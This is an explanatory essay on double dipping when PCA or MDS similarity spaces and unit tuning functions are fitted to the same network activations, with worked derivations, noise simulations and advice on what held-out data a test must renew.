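# Double dipping when a similarity space and tuning functions come from the same network activations

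## Similarity spaces, tuning functions and circular analysis

Circular analysis, or double dipping, is the use of the same data to build an analysis and to evaluate it, when the outcome depends on how the analysis was built. The best-known warnings against it come from brain imaging. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem because they also record many responses at once and need to summarise them.

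One popular way to summarize a network's activations takes two steps. The researcher records the network's responses to a set of inputs and draws a map on which inputs with similar responses lie close together. The researcher then describes each neuron by the part of the map where it responds most. Such a description may fit well partly because the map was drawn partly from that neuron's own responses, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that the network encodes the map's dimensions.

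### From responses to a map

A *stimulus* is one input to the network, such as an image or a token in its context. A *unit* is one measured response channel. It may be a neuron, one dimension of the residual stream (the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to), or one feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of mostly inactive features). The responses of *p* units to *n* stimuli form the *activation matrix* X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) call a row an activity pattern and a column an activity profile.

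Here is a made-up activation matrix for four pictures of dots and three units.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dot | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 dots | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 dots | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 dots | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Each row is a point in a space with three axes, one per unit. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two points measures how differently the network responds to the two pictures. The rows for one dot and two dots differ by 1, 2 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 9, so the distance is 3. The distances between all pairs of pictures form the *representational dissimilarity matrix*, or RDM.

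| | 1 dot | 2 dots | 3 dots | 5 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dot | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 dots | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 dots | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 dots | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The four pictures can be placed on a line at 0, 3, 6 and 12, so that the gap between any two equals their entry in the RDM. This line is a one-dimensional *similarity space*, and the four numbers are the *coordinates* of the stimuli. It looks like a number line because the coordinate goes up by 3 for every added dot. Real activations usually need two or more dimensions, and the space still doesn't preserve all the distances.

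Most maps are made with one of two methods. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) starts from the activation matrix. It subtracts each unit's mean, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. A stimulus's coordinates are its positions along the first few of these directions. *Multidimensional scaling* (MDS) starts from the RDM and searches for positions in a low-dimensional space whose distances match those in the RDM as closely as possible. Classical MDS with Euclidean distances gives the same map as PCA. Rotating or flipping a map doesn't change its distances, so its axes have no meaning until someone interprets them. The ruler, for example, would fit the distances equally well with five dots at 0 and one dot at 12.

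### Tuning functions

A *tuning function* is a formula for a unit's response in terms of some property of the stimulus. The classic example in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) comes from Hubel and Wiesel, who showed cats edges at different angles and found neurons in the visual cortex whose firing depended on the angle. A bell-shaped curve that peaks at the neuron's preferred angle describes this dependence well.

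In that kind of experiment the researcher sets the angle. In the two-step analysis the researcher instead reads the stimulus property off the map, so that the tuning function takes coordinates as its input. Write z = (z₁, z₂) for the position of a stimulus in a two-dimensional similarity space. The linear form is

f(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂,

which describes a unit whose response climbs steadily in one direction across the map. The Gaussian form is

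f(z) = b + a · exp(−‖z − c‖² / 2σ²),

which describes a unit with a favourite place. The centre c is the point where the response peaks. The width σ sets how quickly the response falls off around the centre, the height a is how far the peak rises above the surroundings, and the baseline b is the response far away. At a distance of one σ from the centre the unit still has about 61 per cent of its height, and at two σ about 14 per cent. The linear form has three numbers to fit for each unit and the Gaussian has five, because the centre counts twice. Brain-imaging researchers apply the idea to scans as well, with what they call encoding models, which predict the response at each measured spot in the brain from properties of the stimulus.

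The usual measure of fit is *variance explained*, or R², which is one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations of the responses from their mean. For a least-squares fit with a baseline term, R² lies between 0 and 1 on the data used for fitting. On *held-out* data, which played no part in fitting or selection, R² can be negative because the predictions can be less accurate than guessing the mean.

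The linear form fits the responses to the dot pictures perfectly, with an R² of 1 for all three units. If x is the position on the ruler, unit 1 responds with 1 + x/3, unit 2 with 2x/3 and unit 3 with 8 − 2x/3. Someone who saw only this result might well report three units tuned to number.

### What the geometry leaves open

How do the two descriptions, the map and the tuning functions, constrain each other? Kriegeskorte and Wei give an answer that is lopsided. If one knows the tuning functions of all the units, one can compute the response pattern to every stimulus, and from the patterns every distance. Writing **f**(θ) for the list of all the units' responses to a stimulus with property θ, the distance between stimuli i and j is

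d(θᵢ, θⱼ) = ‖**f**(θᵢ) − **f**(θⱼ)‖.

So the tuning fixes the geometry, by which they mean the full set of distances. Their example is a population of neurons tuned to orientation. With broad tuning curves the response patterns lie nearly on a circle, and the first two principal components take up most of the variance. With narrow curves, two edges 30 degrees apart may already excite entirely different neurons, and so lie as far from each other as two edges 90 degrees apart; the points then need many dimensions. (When the noise in the neurons is correlated or unequal, Kriegeskorte and Wei replace the Euclidean distance with one that corrects for it. A network that returns the same activations whenever it gets the same input has no such noise.)

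The similarity space, however, does not determine the tuning functions. Rotating the whole cloud of points in the response space preserves every distance but changes how the cloud projects onto each unit's axis, so a unit's tuning function may look nothing like the old one. For example, one network might have four units, each responding with 1 to a different one of four stimuli and 0 to the rest. Any two stimuli then differ on exactly two units, so every distance is √2. Another network might have three units that each respond with 1 to two of the stimuli and 0 to the rest: the first unit to stimuli 1 and 2, the second to 1 and 3, and the third to 1 and 4. Any two stimuli again differ on exactly two units, so the RDMs are identical, even though each unit responds to only one stimulus in the first network and to two in the second.

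Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that an analysis of the geometry leaves out which neuron does what, where the neurons sit, and how far the information about a feature is concentrated in a few of them. They regard this as a loss or a gain depending on the question. For a downstream reader that can weight all the units freely, the geometry is what matters. They also caution that two different sets of features, each with suitable assumptions about how strongly the units weight them, can define exactly the same representational model, so a model's success in a comparison does not show that the system uses its particular features.

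This explains the appeal of the two-step analysis. Unlike edges, words and photographs have no ready-made parameter for the experimenter to vary, and a similarity space supplies axes that nobody had to name in advance. Because the RDM disregards the identity and order of the units, researchers can also use it to compare networks of different sizes, or a network with a brain. The RDM does not show how single units behave, and the tuning functions seem to restore that information. But the geometry does not contain the tuning, so the analyst has to return to the activation matrix to find it. The analyst then uses the same data a second time, as the responses to be predicted from the map, although a PCA coordinate is already a weighted sum of those responses.

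### When reuse does harm

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard definition of double dipping as "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis". Double dipping distorts results and invalidates tests whenever the result statistic is not inherently independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the effect in question does not exist. To check for this, the analyst can consider whether the selection step would still push the result in some direction if there were no effect.

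Using a brain atlas to choose a region such as the amygdala passes the check, because the measured responses don't influence the choice. An analysis fails the check if it selects the voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) that respond more to condition A than to condition D, and then tests whether they respond more to A than to B. Voxels whose measured response to A is high by chance are more likely to be selected. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated this case with a region that responded equally to A and B. A test at the 5 per cent level found a difference in 20 of 100 runs, even though the selection had used a proper correction for multiple tests.

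Building a map with PCA counts as selection under the 2009 paper's definition, even though it discards no data. The paper treats weighting and sorting as forms of selection, because selection is just weighting with zeros and ones, and PCA weights units. Continuous weights are, if anything, more dangerous than binary ones, because they leave more room to fit noise. With 100 response patterns and 100 voxels, a linear boundary can always separate two classes perfectly, even when both come from the same distribution, so perfect separation on the data used to set the weights is not evidence that the classes differ.

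In the paper's main demonstration, people in a scanner looked at objects of different categories and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scanning runs to pick the voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both the object category and the task, where chance was 50 per cent. Random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent accuracies. When the researchers chose the voxels from the training runs alone, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant. So one of the two findings was real, and the circular analysis could not show which. The run on random numbers is an example of a *null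 comparison*, which applies the same analysis to data that lack the claimed structure.

The practice was common at the time. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because some claims might not depend on the distorted results and many of the distortions might be small.

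*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a form of circularity that is even closer to the case of the map. It can occur without any selection, when two quantities are computed partly from the same data. Suppose a researcher measures neurons before and after a manipulation, and correlates the later response with the change from the earlier one. Both quantities contain the later response, so even if the two measurements are independent noise with equal variance, the expected correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and one quantity "explains" half of the variance in the other. A unit's response and the PCA coordinates overlap in the same way, because the coordinates are computed partly from that response.

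Network activations usually have no measurement noise, but this removes only one source of accidental variation. A different choice of stimuli would have given a different map, and so might a different *training run*, meaning a network trained afresh from a different random starting point. A map can therefore reflect peculiarities of the stimuli and the training run, just as a set of voxels can reflect scanner noise.

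Reusing data is not wrong in itself. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) object to the blanket rule that using data more than once invalidates inference. They seem right about that rule, but the 2009 definition is narrower. Its supplement includes a harmless example of reuse. Estimating a variance around a sample mean uses the data twice, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for this exactly.

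Description is a harder case. In the dot table, unit 2 rises along the ruler whichever data were used to draw the ruler, and a researcher who wants only to summarise that table can reuse it without misleading anyone. But in the same supplement, Kriegeskorte and colleagues refuse to accept "it is only descriptive" as a general excuse. If researchers choose voxels for showing an effect and then plot the effect in those voxels, the plot exaggerates the effect whether or not anyone runs a test. These positions are consistent because a summary of the matrix in hand may use all of the matrix, whereas a statement about how the network's units would respond to other pictures is an estimate, which reusing the data distorts.

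Most people who fit tuning functions want to make the second kind of statement, and the perfect fit to the dot pictures gives very little support for it, because the number of dots played no part in the calculation. If the four pictures were replaced with four unrelated photographs that happened to produce the same responses, the RDM, the ruler and the R² of 1 would not change. According to the supplement, anyone who reuses data in a test has to ask how often the same search through pure noise would turn up an effect at least as strong. An analyst with a similarity space and well-fitting tuning functions therefore has to ask whether the fit would have been good whatever the network represented.

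## Why coordinates taken from the responses must fit the responses

When the coordinates come from PCA and the tuning functions are linear, an analyst can calculate the average fit from the activation matrix alone, without fitting any tuning functions or knowing what the stimuli were.

### The derivation

Subtract each unit's mean from its column, and call the result X again. The derivation needs one tool, the singular value decomposition, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, treat in the same chapter as PCA. It splits a matrix into a product of three:

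X = USVᵀ.

U has a row for each stimulus and V has a row for each unit. The columns of each matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sᵣ > 0. The number of singular values, r, is the *rank* of X, which is the number of independent directions in which the points vary. The rank can't exceed p, and it can't exceed n − 1 either, because two points always lie on a line, three in a plane, and so on.

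The PCA coordinates are the first k columns of US. Since US = XV, coordinate m of stimulus i is

zᵢₘ = Σⱼ VⱼₘXᵢⱼ,

a sum of that stimulus's responses in which unit j has the weight Vⱼₘ. Now take the column of responses of unit j. The decomposition writes it as

xⱼ = s₁Vⱼ₁u₁ + s₂Vⱼ₂u₂ + … + sᵣVⱼᵣuᵣ,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the columns of U. Regressing xⱼ on the first k coordinates keeps the first k terms and leaves the others as error, because the columns of U are perpendicular. The squared lengths of perpendicular pieces add up, so

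R²ⱼ = (s₁²Vⱼ₁² + … + sₖ²Vⱼₖ²) / (s₁²Vⱼ₁² + … + sᵣ²Vⱼᵣ²).

The denominator is the unit's total sum of squares, which is proportional to its variance. If the analyst averages R² over the units and weights each unit by its variance, the denominators cancel. The squares in each column of V add up to 1, which removes the V's as well. What remains is

weighted average R² = (s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (s₁² + … + sᵣ²).

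The right-hand side is the share of variance in the first k principal components, which most PCA software reports by default. Once this share is reported, saying that the units are, on average, well tuned to the map adds no information, because it restates the same number.

For example, if two units have responses with a mean of zero and the first column of V is (0.8, 0.6), the first coordinate is 0.8 times the response of unit 1 plus 0.6 times the response of unit 2.

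| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Coordinate | Predicted unit 1 | Predicted unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| C | −11 | −2 | −10 | −8 | −6 |
| D | −5 | −10 | −10 | −8 | −6 |

The squared responses add up to 292 for unit 1 and 208 for unit 2, and the squared predictions to 256 and 144. So R² is 88 per cent for unit 1 and 69 per cent for unit 2. The weighted average is 400/500, or 80 per cent, and the squared coordinates also add up to 400 out of 500. (The plain average is 78 per cent. The two averages agree if the analyst first scales all units to the same variance.)

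When k equals the rank of the centred matrix, R² is 1 for every unit. Adding a second coordinate would give this exact fit for the table above. One coordinate was enough for the dot pictures because their centred matrix has rank 1.

PCA coordinates also give the highest weighted average R² that any set of k coordinates can achieve in a linear fit to the same matrix. This follows from a standard property of singular values. Even if a network encoded a property that the researcher had named in advance, coordinates based on that property could at most match the PCA map's score. A high score for the map is therefore no reason to prefer it to a named property with a somewhat lower score.

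### The same coordinates from distances

Some analysts compute an RDM and pass it to MDS instead of running PCA. For classical MDS with Euclidean distances, this makes no difference. The procedure goes back to Torgerson in 1952, and *Generalized Biplots for Multidimensional Scaled Projections* (2017) lists its steps. The analyst squares the distances, subtracts the row and column means, adds back the overall mean, multiplies by −½, and scales each eigenvector of the result by the square root of its eigenvalue.

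To see what the steps do, write out a squared distance between the response patterns to stimuli i and j:

dᵢⱼ² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ.

The first term is constant along a row of the table and the second is constant down a column, so subtracting the row and column means removes both. Multiplying by −½ then leaves XXᵀ, the table of inner products between centred patterns. Substituting X = USVᵀ gives XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ. The eigenvectors are the columns of U, the eigenvalues are the sₘ², and the scaled eigenvectors are the columns of US, which are the PCA coordinates. The two sets of coordinates can differ only by flips of axes or rotations among axes with equal singular values. *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) proves the same equivalence by multiplying the eigenvector equation of the table of inner products by the centred data, which turns it into the eigenvector equation of PCA's covariance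 matrix. The guarantee therefore also holds for coordinates computed from the RDM.

With correlation distance, the guarantee holds exactly only for rescaled responses. Correlation distance is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation, across units, between the response patterns to two stimuli. Suppose the analyst centers each row of the activation matrix on its own mean and scales it to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two such rows is exactly 2(1 − ρ), so if the analyst gives MDS √(1 − ρ) as the distance, the result is the PCA map of the rescaled rows, up to its overall size. This map can fit the original activations at most as well as PCA with the same k.

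Many analysts use 1 − ρ itself as the distance, and then there may be no map that reproduces the distances. For example, if three mean-zero patterns are separated by angles of 30, 30 and 60 degrees, their correlation distances are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, and no triangle has sides of those lengths. In such a case some eigenvalues are negative. Classical MDS discards them, as *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (2026) explains, and the size of the discarded part indicates how rough the approximation is. *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (2020) notes that replacing the inner products with another measure of similarity turns classical MDS into a form of kernel PCA. The coordinates are then usually nonlinear functions of the responses, and no formula gives the fit in advance. But the coordinates still come from the responses they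 are supposed to predict, so the fit is still biased upward, and the analyst has to estimate the bias by simulation.

### Gaussian tuning inherits the guarantee

One might hope that the guarantee is a quirk of linear fits, since a Gaussian tuning function claims something more specific, a favourite place. But a Gaussian can imitate a linear function as closely as one likes. A bell curve is nearly straight at a distance of one σ from its centre, where it stops bending one way and starts bending the other. Put the centre at a distance L from the middle of the map, in the direction of a vector q of length 1, and set σ = L. For positions z that are close to the middle compared with L,

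exp(−‖z − Lq‖² / 2L²) ≈ exp(−½) · (1 + q·z/L).

The right-hand side is linear in z. As L grows, the error shrinks as 1/L² while the slope shrinks only as 1/L, so a taller bell with a more distant centre can have any slope with arbitrarily little curvature. On a one-dimensional map from −1 to 1, a bell centred at 10 with a width of 10 departs from a straight line by less than 0.2 per cent of its total rise.

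If the fitting procedure allows distant centres and large widths, and finds the best solution, the Gaussian fit to a unit is therefore at least as good as the linear fit on the data used for fitting. The share of variance in the first k components is then a lower bound on the share that Gaussian tuning explains. A Gaussian whose centre is far outside the cloud of stimuli and whose width is larger than the map describes a slope, so its centre shouldn't be reported as the unit's preferred location.

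The Gaussian adds further flexibility because its two extra parameters let it fit patterns that no plane can. A bell narrow enough to cover a single stimulus can reproduce that stimulus's response exactly. For a unit that gives independent random responses to 100 stimuli, a spike on the highest response accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance on average. This works on any map in which no two stimuli coincide, even one with random coordinates.

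### How well the map fits pure noise

The guarantee would be harmless if the first few components of meaningless data held a negligible share of the variance. To see how much they hold, suppose that 50 units respond to 100 stimuli with independent random numbers of equal variance, so the responses have no underlying structure, and that the analyst uses one coordinate. The later tests use the same example.

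An arbitrary direction in the response space holds one fiftieth of the variance on average, or 2 per cent. PCA finds the direction that happens to hold the most. The theory of random matrices gives its size when n and p are both large. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, one might expect the measured variances along the principal components (the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix) to be near 1 as well. They spread out instead, as *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) describes, over the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = p/n. Here γ is 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.09 to 2.91. The largest eigenvalue settles at the upper end, and its fluctuations soon become negligible, according to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017). The first component's share of the variance is then

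(1 + √0.5)² / 50 ≈ 5.8 per cent.

That is the limiting value, and the average at this modest size is slightly lower, about 5.6 per cent. This average equals the weighted average R² of the units' tuning functions, by the derivation above.

The variance along a direction equals the R² of a regression only for principal components, so the comparison with 2 per cent needs care. A coordinate of random numbers unrelated to the responses has an expected R² of 1/(n − 1), or 1.0 per cent, because any predictor correlates a little with anything by chance. A coordinate read off an arbitrary direction in the response space gets about 3.0 per cent. It reproduces the 2 per cent of the variance that lies along its own direction, because it is computed from those responses, and it fits about 1 per cent of the rest by chance. So of the 5.6 per cent for PCA, about 1 point comes from chance, 2 points come from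 computing the coordinate from the responses, and 2.6 points come from choosing the best direction.

An R² of 5.6 per cent is small, but a significance test can make it look like a finding. If the analyst applies an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level to each unit's slope, about 40 per cent of these meaningless units will pass. Adjusted R² lowers the 5.6 per cent only to 4.6, because its correction for the number of coordinates assumes that the analyst chose them without looking at the responses.

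The second example also uses pure noise but is closer to a small study of a language model, with 20 stimuli, 4,096 units and ten coordinates. The centred matrix has rank 19, so its variance is divided among at most 19 principal components. The ten largest components must therefore explain at least 10/19, or 52.6 per cent, of the variance in any data with 20 stimuli. For independent noise, the expected figure is between 55 and 56 per cent.

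| Source of the coordinates | 100 stimuli, 50 units, k = 1 | 20 stimuli, 4,096 units, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| Arbitrary directions in the response space | 3.0% | 52.7% |
| PCA of the same responses | about 5.6% | 55–56% |

In the 100-stimulus column, most of the fit comes from taking the coordinates from the responses, whereas in the 20-stimulus column nearly all of it is ordinary overfitting, because ten coordinates and a baseline can fit 20 points well whatever the coordinates are. Replacing the PCA map with one from an independent source would solve the first problem but would barely reduce the second, which requires held-out stimuli.

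Real data contain structure as well as noise, but weak structure changes the score very little. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) gives the limit of the largest eigenvalue when a signal is added to the noise along one direction. Let λ be the signal's variance, with the noise variance set to 1. If λ is no greater than √γ, the limit is the same as with no signal. If λ is greater, the limit is (1 + λ)(1 + γ/λ). In the example with 100 stimuli, the threshold √γ is 0.71. A signal with λ = 1 doubles the variance along its direction but raises the limiting R² only from 5.8 to 5.9 per cent. This is still too high, because that direction's true share of the variance is 2/51, or 3.9 per cent.

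### The objection that the map was made without labels

PCA and MDS are unsupervised, which is a natural defence of the two-step analysis. They use no category labels, ratings or hypothesis, so it may seem that they can't bias the results towards any.

In the two-step analysis, the tuning functions predict the units' responses, and PCA had access to all of them. The responses serve as the labels in this test, so the analysis can be circular even though PCA used no separate labels. Makin and Orban de Xivry's definition of circular analysis doesn't mention labels. The lack of labels would be a good defence if the tuning functions had to predict labels instead. If people had rated the 100 stimuli for pleasantness, and the analyst regressed the ratings on the first principal component, the expected R² in pure noise would be 1.0 per cent. This is the same as for random numbers, because the ratings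 weren't used to make the map, provided that the analyst fixed the number of components in advance.

Geneticists have met the same problem in single-cell data. They often estimate a hidden variable, such as how far each cell has developed, from the counts of all genes, and then test each gene for association with it. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated data without any structure. They drew counts for 500 cells and five genes from a single distribution, used an algorithm to cluster the cells into two groups, and tested whether each gene differed between the groups. All five p-values were small. They then generated 2,000 data sets of 200 cells and ten genes, again with no differences between cells, and used the first principal component of the log-transformed counts as the hidden variable.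 Valid tests give evenly spread p-values when there is no effect, but the ordinary tests again did not. Tutorials for two popular software packages, Seurat and Monocle3, used the same data for estimation and testing.

Chung and Storey (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Variables Driving Systematic Variation*, had found the same thing in data that did contain a real effect. They simulated 1,000 variables and 20 observations, with a difference between the first ten observations and the last ten that affected 50 of the variables. The other 950 were noise. Across 500 such data sets, conventional tests of each variable against the first principal component gave the noise variables p-values that were too small, even with 1,000 variables. The paper also gives the best argument for not worrying, which is that as the number of variables grows, the leading components converge on the real hidden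 variables (under mild assumptions) and each variable contributes very little to the map. A network with thousands of units and a strong common structure is therefore in a better position than the noise examples suggest, but an analyst who doesn't yet know whether the structure is real can't assume that it is strong.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) dissents more generally, arguing that one may test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, provided that the second result is independent of the first. On this view, circularity arises only when the same result both motivates a claim and counts as further support for it. That standard seems reasonable, and the two-step analysis with PCA clearly fails it. The derivation shows that the first result, the share of variance in k components, equals the second, the average R² of the tuning functions.

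### Measuring what reuse contributes

A researcher can measure how much reuse adds to the fit if they can obtain a second, independent sample of the same responses. They make one map from each sample, then use each map to fit the same tuning functions to the sample under test. Both maps are equally noisy, so a difference in fit can't come from one map being better than the other. In the example with 100 stimuli, R² would be 5.6 per cent with the map from the same draw of noise and 1.0 per cent with a map from a second draw, so reuse would account for 4.6 percentage points.

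In a brain imaging study, researchers can get the second sample by presenting the stimuli again. Neufeld and colleagues make one from a single data set by randomly dividing each count into two parts. The parts are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, the parts are correlated, and with enough extra variation the procedure does no better than double dipping. Neither method works for a network that returns identical activations every time, so the second sample has to differ in its stimuli, its units or its training run.

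Reusing the same data doesn't always make the result look better. Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, studied reuse in a different kind of analysis, which predicts facts about people, such as a diagnosis, from brain scans. The usual procedure computes the correlations between the activity of many brain regions. It uses these correlations both as the input to a graph neural network, which averages each region's data with those of its neighbours, and to decide which regions count as neighbours, by keeping the strongest correlations. The same noise therefore affects both the input and the graph. They compared this with using a graph from a separate stretch of the same person's scan. They prove that the difference in prediction error can go either way, depending on what one wants to predict, and that under some further assumptions it is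 small when noise rarely pushes a correlation across the cut-off.

Their real data fit this. In predicting autism diagnoses from 106 regions, using the graph from the same stretch changed accuracy by +0.2, 0.0, +0.9 and −0.6 percentage points at four recording lengths. Only the +0.9 came near statistical significance. Estimating the graph from a short recording instead of the full scan lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

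The sign of the effect is uncertain because both uses of the brain data are inputs to the model. The diagnosis comes from a separate source, and the score is accuracy on people the model hasn't seen, so noise shared by the graph and the features may raise or lower it. With a similarity space and tuning functions, the same activations supply both the coordinates and the responses to be predicted. For PCA coordinates and linear fits scored on the data used for fitting, reuse can never lower the weighted average R², because no other set of k coordinates gives a higher value.

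## Choosing where the coordinates come from and what the test must renew

To run a test that the fit could fail, an analyst has to choose which data to use for the coordinates and which to use for the test. Both choices depend on the claim being tested. Most claims extend beyond the activation matrix being analyzed, so testing them requires data that were not used to construct the similarity space or fit the tuning functions.

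| Claim | What must be new in the test |
|---|---|
| The fit does not depend on noise in the recording | The measurement |
| The same units respond to other stimuli as the tuning functions predict | The stimuli |
| Other units in this network are tuned to the same map | The units |
| Networks trained in this way develop such tuning | The training run |

A test of one claim rarely covers the others. Showing the same pictures again gives new measurements but doesn't test how the units respond to other pictures. Showing new pictures to the same network does test that, but not whether a second network would develop the same map. Researchers call all of these tests cross-validation, so a reader has to check whether the measurements, the pictures or the network were new.

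### New measurements of the same images

*Representational tuning models* (Bergey, Martín-Roldán Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole two-step analysis to human visual cortex. The data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans from eight people who each viewed between 7,000 and 10,000 images up to three times. The analysis covers 12 visual field maps, the earliest of which is V1. Visual field maps are small areas of visual cortex that each contain one representation of the visual image.

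For each area, the researchers set aside the responses to the last presentation of every image and averaged the earlier ones. They computed an RDM from these averages, using correlation distance, and used classical MDS to turn it into a two-dimensional map of the images. They then fitted a circular Gaussian to each voxel's averaged responses. To test the fit, they compared each Gaussian's predictions with the responses they had set aside, which were to the same images.

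The predictions were significantly better than zero in four of the 12 areas (V1, LO-2, TO-1 and PHC-2). R² was below 0.08 in these areas, but it was often about half the *noise ceiling*, the best score that noisy test data allow. Bergey and colleagues used the correlation between the training and test responses as the ceiling. Comparing R² with this correlation is roughly valid because, when two measurements of the same signal are equally noisy, their correlation equals the share of variance that repeats, which is the highest expected R² for any model. The training responses were less noisy than the test responses because they were averages of up to two presentations, so the correlation overestimates the true limit by a factor of at most √2. The models may therefore have explained somewhat more than half of the explainable variance.

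According to the abstract, the models predict responses in higher-level "but not early" visual areas, yet the results list V1, an early area, among the significant ones. The discussion treats poor performance in early areas as a sign that the models aren't simply picking up image contrast. That argument may still hold, since a significant R² can be tiny, but it then depends on how small the V1 score is.

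Bergey and colleagues also tried coordinates from a different area. For the voxels in each target area, they picked the source area whose map best fitted the training responses, and scored the result on the last presentation as before. Average R² was now significantly above zero in eight areas, including V1 and V2, and it was higher than with the area's own map in PHC-1, PHC-2, TO-1 and TO-2. They think the improvement probably comes from being able to choose a source. The choice used only the training responses, so it can't have fitted noise in the test responses. This version also removes the direct overlap, since a voxel's own responses no longer help to place the images, although the images are still the same.

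How much does a new measurement achieve? Imagine voxels whose true responses are unrelated random numbers, fixed for each image but without any structure. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in both measurements, and that the analyst centres both. Let *h* be the share of the training variance that comes from the true responses. Let T be the total sum of squares, and S the part of it that the fit captures in training. Given a training response x, the expected response on the retest is hx, so the expected squared error on the retest is T − 2hS + S. It follows that

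retest R² ≈ (2h − 1) · S/T.

The formula holds for Gaussian tuning as well as linear tuning, provided the height and baseline are free. In the earlier example with 100 stimuli and 50 units, S/T was 5.6 per cent. The retest R² is also 5.6 per cent if the measurements are noiseless, zero if half the training variance is noise, and about −3.4 per cent if four-fifths is noise.

So the retest is hard to pass when the data are noisy. If a voxel's training and test responses correlate at 0.16, and the training response averages two presentations, h is about 0.2, and responses with no structure would score below zero. Bergey and colleagues found positive scores, so their results are evidence that the voxels in an area share some real structure across these images.

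These results are not evidence about other images. The model contains two coordinates for each image, which MDS computed from the responses to that image. A photograph outside the set has no coordinates, so the tuning functions can't predict anything for it until there is a fair way to place it in the space. The next section discusses how to find one.

### The same split in a network

If a network returns the same activations every time, h is 1 and the retest score equals the training score. An analyst who records every stimulus twice, draws the map from the first recording and tests on the second will then get a "cross-validated" R² of 5.6 per cent even for units whose responses are random numbers.

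Sampling doesn't make language models an exception. It is the random choice of each next word from the probabilities that the model computes, and it causes much of the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Sampling happens after the network has produced its activations for a given text, so it doesn't change them. It changes the activations for later words only because those words follow a different text.

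A smaller part of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions matters. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains when this affects a language model. The forward pass, the computation that produces the activations, gives identical results for identical inputs. But a server processes requests together in batches, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also identifies hardware differences as a cause.

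*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes fixing the random seed, which makes sampling repeatable, from using computations that don't depend on the batch, which repeatable activations require. An analyst who runs the network on their own machine with a fixed batch size will normally get the same activations twice. Any differences come from the order in which some numbers were added, so they can't serve as a fresh sample of the unit's behaviour. Unless these differences are large, the retest score will be almost identical to the training score.

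A model fitted to noiseless activations can still overfit, even though its R² is exact for the inputs used. Statisticians face a similar issue with deterministic simulators, which give the same output each time they are run with the same input. *Computer Experiments* notes that the usual random error term is therefore missing, and so explains why a statistical approach is needed at all. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, by Sacks, Welch and colleagues, treats the simulator's output as one realisation of a random process, which makes it possible to estimate the uncertainty of predictions. If an engineer has simulated a crash at 30 and at 50 kilometres an hour, both results are exact for that simulator, but the result at 40 still has to be predicted.

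The objection is correct for a description of the stimuli tested, but claims about tuning usually extend to other stimuli. For the 50 random units, another 100 stimuli would give a first component in an unrelated direction, and it would describe those stimuli just as exactly. In a deterministic network, the map overfits to the particular stimuli chosen.

### When repeats do differ

Some network experiments do have repeats that differ. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units on each pass, gives different activations every time if the analyst leaves it on. In other studies, each row of the activation matrix is the average response to several inputs from one condition. A study of word meanings might record "bank" in 20 sampled sentences, and a study of number might use 20 arrangements of five dots.

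These repeats don't all test the same thing. A second pass with dropout changes only which units are randomly dropped, and the analyst introduced that randomness. A new arrangement of five dots is a new input, so holding out some arrangements shows whether a unit's tuning to "five" persists when the layout changes, but not whether the map extends to six dots.

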